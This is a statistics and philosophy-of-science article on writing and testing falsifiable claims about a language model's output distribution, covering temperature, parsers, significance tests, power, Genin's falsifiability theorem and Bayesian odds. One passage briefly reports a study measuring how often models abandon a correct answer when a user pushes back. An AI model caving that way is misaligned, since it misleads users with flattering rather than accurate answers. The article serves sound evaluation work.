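# Stating and testing falsifiable claims about the output distribution of a language model

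## Output distributions, samples and tests

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that ends the answer. Because the draws are random, the same question can get a different answer on every call. Many claims about language models, such as that a model refuses a certain request, favours one political party or picks 7 when asked for a number, are therefore claims about a frequency, even when they don't mention one. They describe the model's output distribution, which is the probability of each possible response to one prompt under fixed settings. Testing such a claim requires deciding beforehand which results would count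 against it, calling the model repeatedly, and having a way to interpret the answers.

### From token probabilities to text

The probability of a whole response is a product. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, write it as

p(response | prompt) = p(first token | prompt) × p(second token | prompt, first token) × …

and so on to the end of the response. The end matters too. The answer "1" is also the beginning of the answer "10", so the probability of answering 1 has to include the probability that the model stops after that digit. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, multiplies by exactly this factor when computing how probable each number is as an answer.

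Decoding settings change the token probabilities before a token is drawn. The most familiar setting is temperature, written τ. The model gives each token i a raw score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule p_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ). *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, lists this rule with the other common settings. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already most likely, and in the limit of zero the top token has probability 1. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) points out that this limit, greedy decoding, is still a distribution, with all its mass on a single token. Another setting, top-p, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales the remaining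 probabilities to sum to 1.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a model always answers with a single token and, at temperature 1, gives the numbers 7, 3, 8 and 5 the probabilities in the first column.

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.700 | 0.915 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.206 |
| 8 | 0.070 | 0.009 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0 |

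The claim "This model answers 7 at least 90% of the time" is false in the first column, true in the second and false in the third, even though the model and the prompt are the same in all three.

Sampling settings change the output distribution of real models. Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for a random integer between 1 and 30 and computed the share of its most probable number among valid answers. This share was 0.358 at temperature 1, 0.579 at temperature 0.7, and 0.799 at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95. On a second computer with a different number format, the last figure was 0.683, although the two machines nearly agreed before the top-p cut (0.579 and 0.581). A tiny rounding difference near the cut-off can determine whether a token stays in the draw.

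The prompt includes the user's message, any system instructions, any earlier conversation and the template that the software wraps around the message. With its default template, Qwen3-0.6B begins by opening a block of reasoning with probability 0.99965, so it almost never starts with a digit. Ansari closed that block in the template and so measured a different output distribution. In practice, an output distribution is specific to a prompt, a model version and a set of decoding settings. Two testers who differ in any of these are measuring different distributions, so they can disagree without either having made a mistake.

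### Responses and outcomes

For most purposes nobody cares whether the model wrote "7", "7." or "I'd go with seven". The feature of the response that matters to the claim is the outcome, here the number stated. A parser is the fixed rule, program or judge that maps each response to an outcome. The probability of an outcome is then the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that the parser maps to it:

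P(outcome) = Σ p(response | prompt), over every response with that outcome.

In Wagner and Abend's coin-toss example, the possible outcomes are heads, tails and invalid response. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, likewise use a separate symbol for answers that contain extra words or fall outside the permitted range. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 returned a number outside the range given in the prompt in two test configurations.

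Parsers differ in strictness. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested random choice and accepted only a number, letter or decimal with no surrounding text. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of random draws, uses a second language model as the parser and instructs it to return a null result when it cannot confidently identify a final number.

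The choice of parser can decide the result. At temperature 0.7, Qwen3-0.6B had a 0.15 probability of giving a bare number from 1 to 30 and then stopping. Often it opened with a word such as "Sure" instead. The answer was 15 in 57.9% of valid outputs and in about 9% of all calls (0.15 × 0.579). The claim that 15 is the answer "more than half the time" is therefore true of valid outputs but false of all calls. A lenient parser that extracted the number from "Sure, here is one: 15" would give another figure, since it would move probability from the invalid outcome to the numbers.

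Once responses have become outcomes, two distributions are easy to compare. The usual measure is the total variation distance: take the difference between the two probabilities of each outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum. It runs from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. For the first two columns of the table above it is

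½ × (0.215 + 0.125 + 0.061 + 0.028) ≈ 0.21.

Lowering the temperature has moved about 21% of the probability from one set of answers to another. Arabi and colleagues give an equivalent and often more useful reading of the distance, as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of outcomes. In the table, the set with the largest gap contains only the number 7, whose probability rises from 0.700 to 0.915.

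### Probability, frequency and self-description

The model's probability of an outcome depends on the model, prompt and settings, and it exists whether or not anyone calls the model. For short answers from a model with public weights, a tester can sometimes compute this probability directly, as Ansari did. Testers usually can't do this for a model behind a company's interface. The computation is also infeasible for long answers and for models that reason before answering, because it would require summing over far too many possible texts.

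This probability describes only the model's behaviour. Suppose a biased coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. A model that estimates this bias exactly may still answer "heads" every time it is asked which way the coin will land, because heads is always the best single guess. Wagner and Abend use a case of this kind to distinguish a model's probability of giving an answer from the probability of the event that the answer describes.

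A tester finds the frequency in a sample by making calls and counting. This frequency estimates the probability and differs from it by chance. To check the computed figures, Ansari also drew 5,000 responses from Qwen3-0.6B. Only about 720 were valid, and the number 15 appeared in 58.7% of those, against a computed 57.9%. Chance could easily produce this gap of 0.8 percentage points with 720 draws, or a gap of 8 points with 20 draws.

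A model's description of its own frequencies is a third quantity, and a poor substitute for the other two. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, for instance how often they dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back, and asked the same models to predict those rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were shown the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The frontier models in the study showed no detectable gain in knowledge specific to themselves. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) scored how faithfully a written summary reflects the spread of answers a model would give. They found that even reasoning models struggle to write such a summary unaided, but that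 drawing a set of answers first and then summarising them works. Jang and colleagues found that a model can also describe a requested distribution correctly and then fail to sample from it.

### A claim and a test

Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 10. In 200 calls at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff, the model answered 7 in 97% of them. In Ansari's data on instruction-tuned models, 7 was also the most probable answer for this range in 28 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format. The running example will be a somewhat weaker claim than the gpt-4o result, that the model answers 7 in at least 90% of calls when asked for a whole number from 1 to 10.

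The claim is true of every distribution that gives 7 a probability of 0.90 or more, however the remaining probability is divided among the other numbers, and false of all others.

The tester checks the claim with an evaluation run, which is one planned collection of N samples that follows a written protocol and ends in one verdict. Suppose N is 20 and each answer comes from a separate call. Before the first call, the tester writes down a refutation rule, the set of results that will count as refuting the claim. One possible rule is that the claim is refuted if 15 or fewer of the 20 answers are 7.

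Testers should decide how to sort the possible outcomes before the run, because they can always find something improbable in the data afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) gives an example adapted from the statistician Ronald Fisher. A student claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and she gets five cups out of five right. If she were guessing, the probability of that would be 1/32, about 3%, but so would the probability of any other sequence of right and wrong answers, such as right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. Five correct answers stand out as evidence against guessing only after someone has decided to sort the sequences by the number correct.

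A refutation rule can go wrong in two ways. The first is to reject a true claim. The significance level, written α, is the largest probability of this error that the tester will allow, and is commonly set at 5%. In the example, a true claim is most likely to be rejected when the model answers 7 exactly 90% of the time. If the calls are independent, such a model gives 15 or fewer sevens in 4.3% of runs, which is within the 5% limit. Raising the cut-off to 16 would increase the figure to 13.3%, which is above the limit. A model that answers 7 in 97% of calls satisfies the claim by a wider margin, and the rule wrongly rejects the claim in fewer than 3 runs in 10,000.

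The rule can also fail to reject a false claim. Power is the probability that the rule rejects the claim when a specified alternative is true, so it depends on the alternative. If the model answers 7 in 70% of calls, the rule rejects the claim in 76% of runs. If the true rate is 80%, the rule rejects the claim in only 37% of runs. A 20-call run that does not reject the claim is therefore weak support for it.

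Suppose the run yields 14 sevens. The rule counts the claim as refuted, as it would for 15 sevens or none. The p-value shows how far into the rejection region the result fell. It is the probability, if the claim is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here, the probability of 14 or fewer sevens at a true rate of 90% is 1.1%. The p-value is also the lowest significance level at which the tester could have rejected the claim on this result.

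The calculation behind the 1.1% assumes that the claim is true and works out what data to expect, so 1.1% is not the probability that the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a population of students who take a tea-tasting test. How many of the students who pass really have the talent depends on how many had it to begin with, which the test doesn't measure.

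### Improbable is not impossible

A single black swan contradicts the statement that all swans are white, without any need for a significance level. No sample of outputs can contradict the claim about the number 7 in this way. If the model answers 7 exactly 90% of the time, the probability of 20 calls without a single 7 is 10⁻²⁰. Nobody will ever see this happen, but it is logically possible. Nor can 20 sevens in 20 calls prove the claim, because a model that answers 7 only half the time will produce that result about once in a million runs.

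The same holds for nearly every claim about an output distribution, because any finite sample is compatible with almost any such distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature never reduces a token's probability to zero. Without truncation, therefore, every finite response has a nonzero probability, and so does every finite sample of responses. Truncation settings such as top-p do set some probabilities to zero, as with the number 5 in the last column of the table above. Claims that a probability is exactly zero or one are also exceptions, since a single answer of 7 refutes "the model never answers 7".

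The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement must be refutable, faced this problem for probability statements in general. People often liken statistical testing to his method of conjecture and refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the association "somewhat misleading", because rejecting a hypothesis that makes the data too improbable differs from rejecting one that makes them impossible. A tester who rejects the claim after seeing 14 sevens does so because the claim makes that result too improbable, and the same rule would reject a true claim in up to one run in twenty.

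## Whether a statement of probability can be refuted

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) conceded that statements of probability are not strictly refutable, which put them at odds with his own criterion for empirical science. If a coin that supposedly lands heads half the time keeps landing heads, anyone would drop the claim in practice. Yet the claim implies that long runs of heads will occur if the tossing goes on long enough. Observing several such runs does not refute the claim either, because a defender can treat them all as part of one longer, rarer sequence of tosses, which the claim also allows.

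Physicists nevertheless reject probability hypotheses, and they usually know when to. Popper called this "practical falsification" and thought it required "a methodological decision to regard highly improbable events as ruled out". He then asked what justifies that decision and how improbable an event must be before it is ruled out.

### Why rule anything out

Without some such decision, any observation can be explained as chance. Popper's example is the law of gravity. Suppose that particles really move at random. There is a tiny probability that for some period they will all happen to move as the law of gravity requires, and if the universe lasts long enough, such a period is almost certain to come. Someone could therefore maintain that we are living in that period and that there is no law of gravity. Similarly, someone who claims that a model answers 7 half the time could attribute twenty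 sevens in a row to luck, and the next two thousand as well, but they could then learn nothing from counting the answers.

Popper therefore proposed never to explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. He didn't deny that freak results happen, but a physicist who saw one couldn't reproduce it, and so would never know whether it was an observational error. A deviation refutes the hypothesis when experimenters can reproduce it. This rule suits language models rather well, because a tester can often repeat a run within minutes. A model that answers 7 exactly 90% of the time gives 15 or fewer sevens in 4.3% of 20-call runs, but does so in both runs of a pair only 0.2% of the time.

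Popper thought that it hardly matters where the line is drawn in physics, where effects such as gas pressure come from enormous numbers of molecular collisions. The same is true of a million coin tosses. If the tester ignores possibilities with a total probability of one in a thousand, a fair coin should give between 49.84% and 50.16% heads. If the tester ignores only one in a million, the range becomes 49.76% to 50.24%, so making the ignored probability a thousand times smaller moves each limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

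Small samples don't have this property. With 20 tosses, a significance level of one in a thousand allows anything from 3 to 17 heads, while a level of one in a million allows every possible result, including no heads. Someone who runs 20 calls has to choose a significance level, and the choice will sometimes determine whether the claim is rejected.

### Which improbable results should count

A probability cutoff isn't enough to refute a hypothesis, because a result can be improbable without being strange. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the probability of exactly 500,000 heads is only 0.0008. It would be absurd to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair after this result, since no other number of heads is more probable.

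The philosopher Gillies (1971), in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, proposed a rule to replace the vague decision. In outline, the tester picks a set of results whose combined probability would be very low if the hypothesis were true, and treats the hypothesis as falsified if the observed result falls in that set. Fisher's significance tests have the same structure, as does the rule that 15 or fewer sevens in 20 calls refute the claim about the number 7. In a footnote added in 1972, Popper described Gillies's work as a new solution to his problem.

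The statistician Jerzy Neyman had already seen the difficulty with proposals of this kind. Many different sets of results are improbable under the same hypothesis, and the hypothesis does not determine which one to use. Redhead (1974), in *On Neyman's Paradox and the Theory of Statistical Tests*, pointed out that two such conventions may disagree about every sample, which Genin (2022), in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, calls a "dramatic expression" of the objection.

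A coin example shows how this happens. Two testers agree to toss a coin 20 times to test the hypothesis that it is fair and its tosses are independent. One counts heads and will call the hypothesis refuted if there are 5 or fewer or 15 or more, which happens in 4.1% of runs with a fair coin. The other counts switches, meaning tosses that differ from the one before, and will call the hypothesis refuted if there are 4 or fewer or 15 or more out of a possible 19, which happens in 1.9% of runs with a fair coin. Here are two records they might get.

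| Record | Heads | Switches | Verdict from heads | Verdict from switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT | 10 | 19 | not refuted | refuted |
| HHHTHHHHTHHHTHHHHTHH | 16 | 8 | refuted | not refuted |

Both testers have followed the rule, and each has even chosen the values of the count that are least probable for a fair coin. We can't choose between their sets by comparing the probabilities of individual sequences, because, as in the tea-tasting example, all sequences are equally likely under the hypothesis. For any record, one person could have written down an improbable set that contains it, and another person an improbable set that doesn't.

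Neyman and Egon Pearson concluded that a tester has to consider what might be true if the hypothesis is false. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman–Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, says this answers a question Fisher never raised: why a tester should use one test statistic rather than another. A Neyman–Pearson test starts from a hypothesis and a class of alternatives. The best of the rules that keep false rejections below a chosen limit is the one most likely to reject a false hypothesis.

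This settles the dispute between the two testers once they say what they suspect. If the alternative is a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, with independent tosses, the rule based on heads rejects in 80% of runs and the rule based on switches in only 30%. If the alternative is a device that strictly alternates, the rule based on heads never rejects and the rule based on switches always does. Strict alternation would be an odd thing to suspect in separate calls to a language model with no shared context, but it is reasonable to suspect in a list of tosses that a model writes in a single response, where each item can depend on the ones before it.

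According to Genin, falsificationists such as Gillies object that this strategy restricts the alternatives artificially. The objection has some force, because a rule is only best relative to a list of alternatives, and the truth may not be on the list. A tester who considers only other rates of heads will keep passing the alternating device, however long the test runs.

Even with a short list of alternatives, there may be no single best rule. The rule "15 or more heads refute fairness" catches a coin with a 70% rate of heads in 42% of runs, but it catches a coin with a 30% rate in only about 4 runs in 100,000. The mirror-image rule, which refutes fairness when there are few heads, has these two rates reversed. A tester can combine the rules, but at the same significance level the combined rule catches each coin somewhat less often than the rule specialised for that coin. Genin writes that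 "one must always favor some alternative over others".

The claim that a model answers 7 at least 90% of the time is an easier case because all the alternatives are on one side, below 90%, and a low count of sevens is the best evidence for any of them. If the calls are independent, rejecting the claim when there are 15 or fewer sevens has at least as much power against every alternative as any other rule with the same significance level. But the tester has excluded every kind of dependence from the alternatives by assuming independence.

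### Which claims are refutable

Genin, a philosopher at Tübingen, accepts that every rule for when to call a hypothesis refuted is somewhat arbitrary. He asks instead which hypotheses are refutable at all, taking his cue from Redhead, who wrote that "Popper demands in science refutability, not refutation". If every reasonable convention for refutation made the same hypotheses refutable, people could agree on whether a claim is testable even if they disagreed about significance levels.

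His model is an ordinary universal claim such as "all ravens are black". Someone who tests it can suspend judgement until a raven of another colour turns up. This method never rejects the claim wrongly, and if the claim is false, a patient observer will eventually reject it. A test of a probability can't meet the first condition, so Genin weakens it. A hypothesis is falsifiable if, for every α above zero, however small, there is a plan that fixes a refutation rule for each sample size and has two properties:

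- if the hypothesis is true, the probability of rejecting it is at most α at every sample size;
- if the hypothesis is false, the probability of rejecting it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

The definition assumes that the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution. If the test does not reject the claim, the tester suspends judgement rather than accepting it.

The main theorem, which Genin proved with Kevin Kelly and then extended, is that under weak conditions the falsifiable hypotheses are exactly the closed sets in the weak topology. A hypothesis here is the set of distributions that would make it true. In the weak topology, a sequence of distributions approaches a limit if the probability of every event that a tester could actually check approaches its probability under the limit. With finitely many outcomes, this just means that the probability of each outcome approaches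 its probability under the limit. A set is closed if no sequence of distributions inside it approaches a distribution outside it.

For a claim about a single rate p, such as the probability that a model's answer is "heads" or contains some phrase X, this means checking whether a series of rates that satisfy the claim can approach a rate that doesn't.

| Claim | Rates allowed | Series approaching an excluded rate | Falsifiable? |
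|---|---|---|---|
| Heads exactly half the time | p = 0.5 | none | yes |
| Heads at some rate other than half | p ≠ 0.5 | 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001, … → 0.5 | no |
| X at least 1% of the time | p ≥ 0.01 | none | yes |
| Sometimes X | p > 0 | 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001, … → 0 | no |
| Never X | p = 0 | none | yes |

The series matters because a small change in the rate makes only a small change in the probability of any result. Suppose the claim is "the model sometimes says X", but in fact it never does, and a tester finds no X in 1,000 calls. A model that says X once in a million calls satisfies the claim, yet it would also produce no X in 1,000 calls 99.9% of the time. A rule that rejects the claim on this result would therefore almost always reject it for that model, even though the claim is true.

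Making more calls doesn't help refute the claim that a model says X at some rate above zero. For any number of calls, there is a positive rate so low that the model will almost certainly not say X in any of them. If a test rejects the claim with probability at most 5% at every rate above zero, then it also rejects with probability at most 5% at zero, because the probability of rejection varies continuously with the rate. The test's power against the only alternative, a rate of zero, is therefore at most 5% however many calls are made.

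The claim that a model says X at least 1% of the time can be tested statistically. If the model says X in exactly 1% of calls, the probability of seeing no X in 299 calls is 4.95%, and it is lower at higher rates. A tester can therefore reject the claim at the 5% significance level after 299 calls without an X. If the model never says X, this test will always reject the claim.

"Sometimes" is unfalsifiable, even though it is equivalent to a list of falsifiable claims joined by "or": at least 1%, or at least 0.1%, or at least 0.01%, and so on without end. Genin notes that joining finitely many falsifiable claims with "or" always produces a falsifiable claim, but joining infinitely many may not. Joining falsifiable claims with "and" always produces a falsifiable claim. For example, the claim that a model picks each of the numbers from 1 to 10 with probability 0.1 is falsifiable because it consists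 of ten falsifiable claims joined by "and".

The table also shows that a claim can be falsifiable when its denial is not, as with "exactly half". A tester who rejects "exactly half" still has good grounds to assert the denial, and Genin calls claims of this sort verifiable. A single observed answer containing X conclusively verifies "the model sometimes says X". Genin also warns against treating unfalsifiable hypotheses as unscientific, since many important causal hypotheses are neither falsifiable nor verifiable in his sense.

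Some failures are only technical. "More than 90% of the time" isn't closed, because the rates 0.91, 0.901, 0.9001 and so on all satisfy the claim but approach 0.90, which doesn't. "At least 90%" is closed, but the same rule tests both claims and will eventually reject both if the true rate is 89%. They differ only when the rate is exactly 90%, where the stricter claim is false but no test can reliably show it. The failure is more serious for "sometimes X", which is false only when the rate is zero, because no test can reliably show that the rate is zero.

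### Rejected eventually

Genin's definition sets no limit on the number of samples. If a falsifiable claim is false, the probability of rejecting it approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but it may take a very large number to get close. Someone who can do only one run needs to know how likely that run is to reject the claim if it is false.

The 20-call rule for "heads exactly half the time" rejects the claim at 5 or fewer or at 15 or more heads. It does so in 80% of runs if the true rate is 80%, in 13% if the rate is 60%, and in 4.2% if the rate is 51%. It also rejects the claim in 4.1% of runs for a model that really does answer heads half the time, so a run can barely distinguish this model from one with a rate of 51%. Larger runs can detect smaller differences, but rates even closer to 50% remain hard to detect. With a 5% significance level, it takes roughly 20,000 calls to have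 an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 51%, and roughly 2 million to detect 50.1%.

The argument about approaching rates therefore also applies to falsifiable claims when the size of the run is fixed. Genin states a strong form of it, that no test of an exact hypothesis such as p = 0.5 has more power than its significance level, where power means the worst-case probability of rejection over all alternatives. This is because some alternative is always too close to the hypothesis to be reliably distinguished from it. The same is true of "at least 1%". The 299-call rule always rejects that claim if the model never says X, but it rejects in only 6.7% of runs if X appears in 0.9% of calls. One run can have good power only against alternatives at least some stated distance from the claim, and the tester has to choose that distance.

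Adding one more sample often doesn't make a false claim easier to reject. The 20-call rule for the claim about the number 7 has a power of 76% if the true rate is 70%. With 21 calls, rejecting at 16 or fewer sevens would raise the false rejection rate to 5.2%, over the 5% limit. The tester therefore has to keep the cut-off at 15, and power falls to 64%. Power doesn't get back above 76% until the run has 24 calls.

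Genin shows the same sawtooth for a standard test of whether a coin favours heads, where power drops by more than 7 percentage points between 31 and 33 tosses. He thinks this is a defect in a method that other people are supposed to use, because a second laboratory that collects a larger sample shouldn't have a worse chance of confirming a correct rejection. So he adds a third requirement, that a larger sample may never lower the probability of a correct rejection by more than α, and proves that exactly the same hypotheses remain falsifiable. His proof uses a fairly practical construction in which the tester, at a bad sample size, discards a few samples to reach the nearest good size below it.

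### What a claim gains by surviving

Popper also held that surviving serious attempts at refutation counts in a hypothesis's favour. Mayo and Spanos (2006) made this a requirement on statistical evidence, which they call severity. Roughly, evidence tests a hypothesis severely if less favourable evidence would probably have turned up had the hypothesis been false. Severity matters because agreement with a claim is bad evidence for it if such agreement is very easy to find, as Mayo (2018) argues in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)*, an extract from her book on severe testing.

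Suppose that 20 calls produce 18 sevens. The refutation rule doesn't reject the claim that the rate is at least 90%. But a model with a rate just below 90% would give fewer than 18 sevens in only about 32% of runs, so this isn't a severe test, because the claim could easily pass even if it were false. The same result is a severe test of the weaker claim that the rate is at least 70%, because a model just below 70% would give fewer than 18 sevens in 96% of runs. A larger sample can severely test the 90% claim too. Jang and colleagues got a 7 in 97% of 200 calls to gpt-4o, and a model just below 90% would give a lower percentage more than 99.9% of the time.

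Genin declines to define a falsifiable hypothesis as one that can be severely tested, because that would be "too radical a revision of falsifiability". The definition would exclude exact hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that a coin is precisely fair. No evidence can severely test precise fairness, because whatever sequence of tosses someone observes, a very slightly biased coin could have produced one equally favourable to the hypothesis. Genin nevertheless regards precise fairness as a textbook example of a falsifiable hypothesis, since enough tosses will reveal any particular bias.

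A tester can use both ideas. The claim that the rate is exactly half can fail a test, as Genin's definition requires, but passing a test gives it little support. If 10,000 calls give 5,000 heads, the tester has severely tested the claim that the rate is within 2 percentage points of half, but has not shown that it is exactly half.

### Odds between rivals

Bayesians object to the whole enterprise. In their view, a hypothesis has a probability that reflects how strongly someone should believe it, and data change that probability by a definite rule. For two rival hypotheses, the rule is

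odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | first hypothesis) / P(data | second hypothesis).

The final fraction is the likelihood ratio, which can also be read as the payoff of a bet. Nothing in this rule corresponds to a refutation. Samples shift the odds between rival hypotheses, but the odds never reach zero unless the data are impossible under one of them.

Under the refutation rule, the run with 14 sevens in 20 calls refutes a rate of 90% or more. This result is about 22 times as probable at a rate of 70% as at 90%, so someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of 90% over 70% should still favour 90%, by almost 5 to 1. If the only serious rival were a rate of 99%, the result would strongly favour 90%, because it is about 260,000 times as probable at 90% as at 99%. Bayesians conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether 14 sevens refute a rate of 90% until someone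 has named the rivals and said how plausible they were beforehand.

The disagreement affects the numbers people report. The statistician Berger says that, for many kinds of testing, Fisher, Neyman and the Bayesian Harold Jeffreys could have reached considerably different conclusions from the same data. Suppose a coin gives 15 heads in 20 tosses. The p-value for fairness, counting results at least this lopsided in either direction, is 4.1%, so a test at the 5% level rejects fairness. A Bayesian who began with even odds between "fair" and "biased", and thought all biases equally likely, would still give the fair coin a probability of about 24%.

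One of Mayo's replies is that the obvious Bayesian translation of falsification, which counts a hypothesis as falsified when it gives the data a low probability, "could not work". Any outcome described in enough detail is improbable, as with the sequences of 20 tosses above. Another is that comparing two hypotheses doesn't falsify either of them, since the comparison will still favor one when both are wrong. In the example, it favors a rate of 90% over a rate of 99% by a huge margin, although 14 sevens would be unusually few for a model at either rate.

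She allows that a Bayesian can add a rule, such as rejecting a hypothesis when its probability falls below some threshold. But the Bayesian would then have to justify the rule by showing that it isn't often mistaken, and significance levels and power were meant to measure how often a procedure leads to errors.

This last reply seems right for anyone who has to end a run with a verdict. The Bayesian point about rivals still stands, and Neyman and Pearson had largely accepted it when they made tests depend on alternatives. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether prior odds should enter the verdict. For language models, this matters most when the run is small. If 200 calls gave 140 sevens, the same 70% share as before, the likelihood ratio in favour of a rate of 70% over 90% would be more than 20 trillion, so prior odds of 100 to 1 wouldn't change anyone's conclusion.

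The two camps also agree more about which claims are testable than about how to test them. Genin argues that a hypothesis that a Bayesian method can falsify is also falsifiable in his sense, on any of several reasonable ways of matching the two frameworks. He leaves the converse open. A Bayesian who wants to reject "the model sometimes says X" therefore faces the same obstacle as everyone else, unless their prior beliefs already exclude very low rates.

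## Writing the claim so that it forbids something

The claim that a model answers 7 at least 90% of the time is refutable in principle, but it is hard to refute in practice if it doesn't specify the model version, the temperature, or how to count malformed answers. If a tester gets 14 sevens in 20 calls, someone defending the claim can fairly reply that it was about an earlier version of the model, that the temperature was too high, or that five of the other six answers were malformed and shouldn't count, which would leave 14 sevens in 15.

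To turn a loose sentence into a distribution claim, its author first decides which outcome the sentence is about. The author then describes how to collect answers and determine the outcome from them, in enough detail that two testers would do the same thing. Next, the author states which probabilities of the outcome the claim allows. Finally, the author checks the claim by writing down a set of results that would refute it, and keeps working on the claim if no such results come to mind.

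### Describing the calls

The claim should give a dated version of the model, because a provider can change the model behind a name. It should also include the exact text of the prompt, because small changes of wording can have large effects. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had models label business texts and found that choices such as the phrasing of the prompt or the model used could move the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The prompt text should include the system prompt, or a note that there is none.

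The claim also has to specify the decoding settings, whether the model reasons before answering, and the maximum response length, which is easy to overlook. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) gave six models medical scenarios and capped each response at 2,048 tokens. GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of its 600 calls, and in 85 of these it had used all 2,048 tokens. Gringras couldn't tell whether a filter had blocked the answers or the model had run out of tokens before writing anything visible, because he hadn't saved the provider's reason for stopping. GPT-5.2 also doesn't accept a temperature setting, so it ran at its default while the other five models ran at 0.7.

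Another choice is how many answers to request in one call. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tried two methods in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They requested "exactly ONE random number" in each of 1,000 independent calls, then used batch generation to request all 1,000 values in a single response. The models passed more of the tests with batch generation, so a claim that holds for one method can fail for the other.

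A claim about batches must also state how to treat a list that is too long or too short, because *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models had trouble producing as many values as the prompt requested. The claim must also distinguish "the first number in the list is 7" from "a number in the list is 7". In the same paper, the first values, taken across lists, did not follow the requested distribution, even where the lists as a whole came fairly close to it.

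### Reading the answers

Suppose a model writes "I'd say 3, or rather 7". The parser in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, takes the first valid option number in the response, so it would record 3. The parser in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, takes the last valid answer because a model may revise its reasoning, so it would record 7. Either rule is defensible if the author chooses it before the run. If the parser is another language model, the claim should name that model and include its instructions. In Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025), two language models judged whether responses to harmful requests were refusals, and they agreed on only 89.1% of the labels.

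The author also has to decide whether invalid answers count. The number Qwen3-0.6B gave most often made up more than half of its valid answers but appeared as a valid answer in only about 9% of all calls, and both ways of counting are common. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* counts invalid answers as wrong in one measure and leaves them out of another. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that neither figure can replace the other, because high agreement among valid answers doesn't show that a model reliably gives valid answers.

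In *IatroBench*, the direction of one result depended on whether empty responses were counted. Gringras presented the same medical problem once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's, and scored each response from 0 to 4 for how much important information it left out. An empty response scored 4. With empty responses included, GPT-5.2 appeared to leave out more for doctors than for patients, by 0.52 points. Without them, it left out more for patients, by 0.41 points.

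### Eight forms of claim

Once the calls and the outcome are fixed, the author can say which probabilities the claim allows.

| Form | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it never answers 11 | A single 11 |
| At most | It answers 7 at most 20% of the time | Too many sevens |
| At least | It answers 7 at least 90% of the time | Too few sevens |
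| Exactly | It answers "heads" exactly half the time | Too many or too few heads |
| Between | It answers 7 between 85% and 95% of the time | A share of sevens too far outside the range |
| More often than | It answers 7 more often than 3 | Clearly more threes than sevens |
| Equal to a full distribution | It gives each number from 1 to 10 with probability 0.1 | Counts too far from one tenth each |
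| Same distribution as another model | The old and new versions give each number equally often | Too large a difference between samples from the two |

The refutation rule has to define words such as "too many" for every form of claim except "never". But "never" claims are very sensitive to parser errors. If a parser wrongly reports the forbidden outcome for one in a thousand harmless responses, a run of 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of refuting a true claim.

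"More often than" compares two probabilities without fixing either one. A model that answers 7 in 4% of calls and 3 in 2% satisfies the example in the table, and so does a model that answers 7 in 90% and 3 in 5%. Only answers of 3 or 7 help test the claim, so 200 calls may yield just a dozen useful answers.

A claim about a full distribution is false if any one probability is wrong, so in practice it needs a stated tolerance. When comparing models, the tester must also decide which differences matter. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether changing the prompt or model alters the output distribution. They compare responses by similarity of meaning, so two phrasings of the same advice count as nearly the same. They warn that finding no difference means there is no detectable shift in meaning and does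 not imply that the distributions of text are identical.

A wider region makes a claim safer and less informative. With 20 calls and a 5% significance level, 15 or fewer sevens refute "at least 90%", 10 or fewer refute "at least 70%", and 5 or fewer refute "at least 50%". If the true rate is 80%, only the first of these claims is false. "Between 0% and 100%" can't be false, so it gives no information. Popper argued more generally that a statement gives more information about the world the more it rules out.

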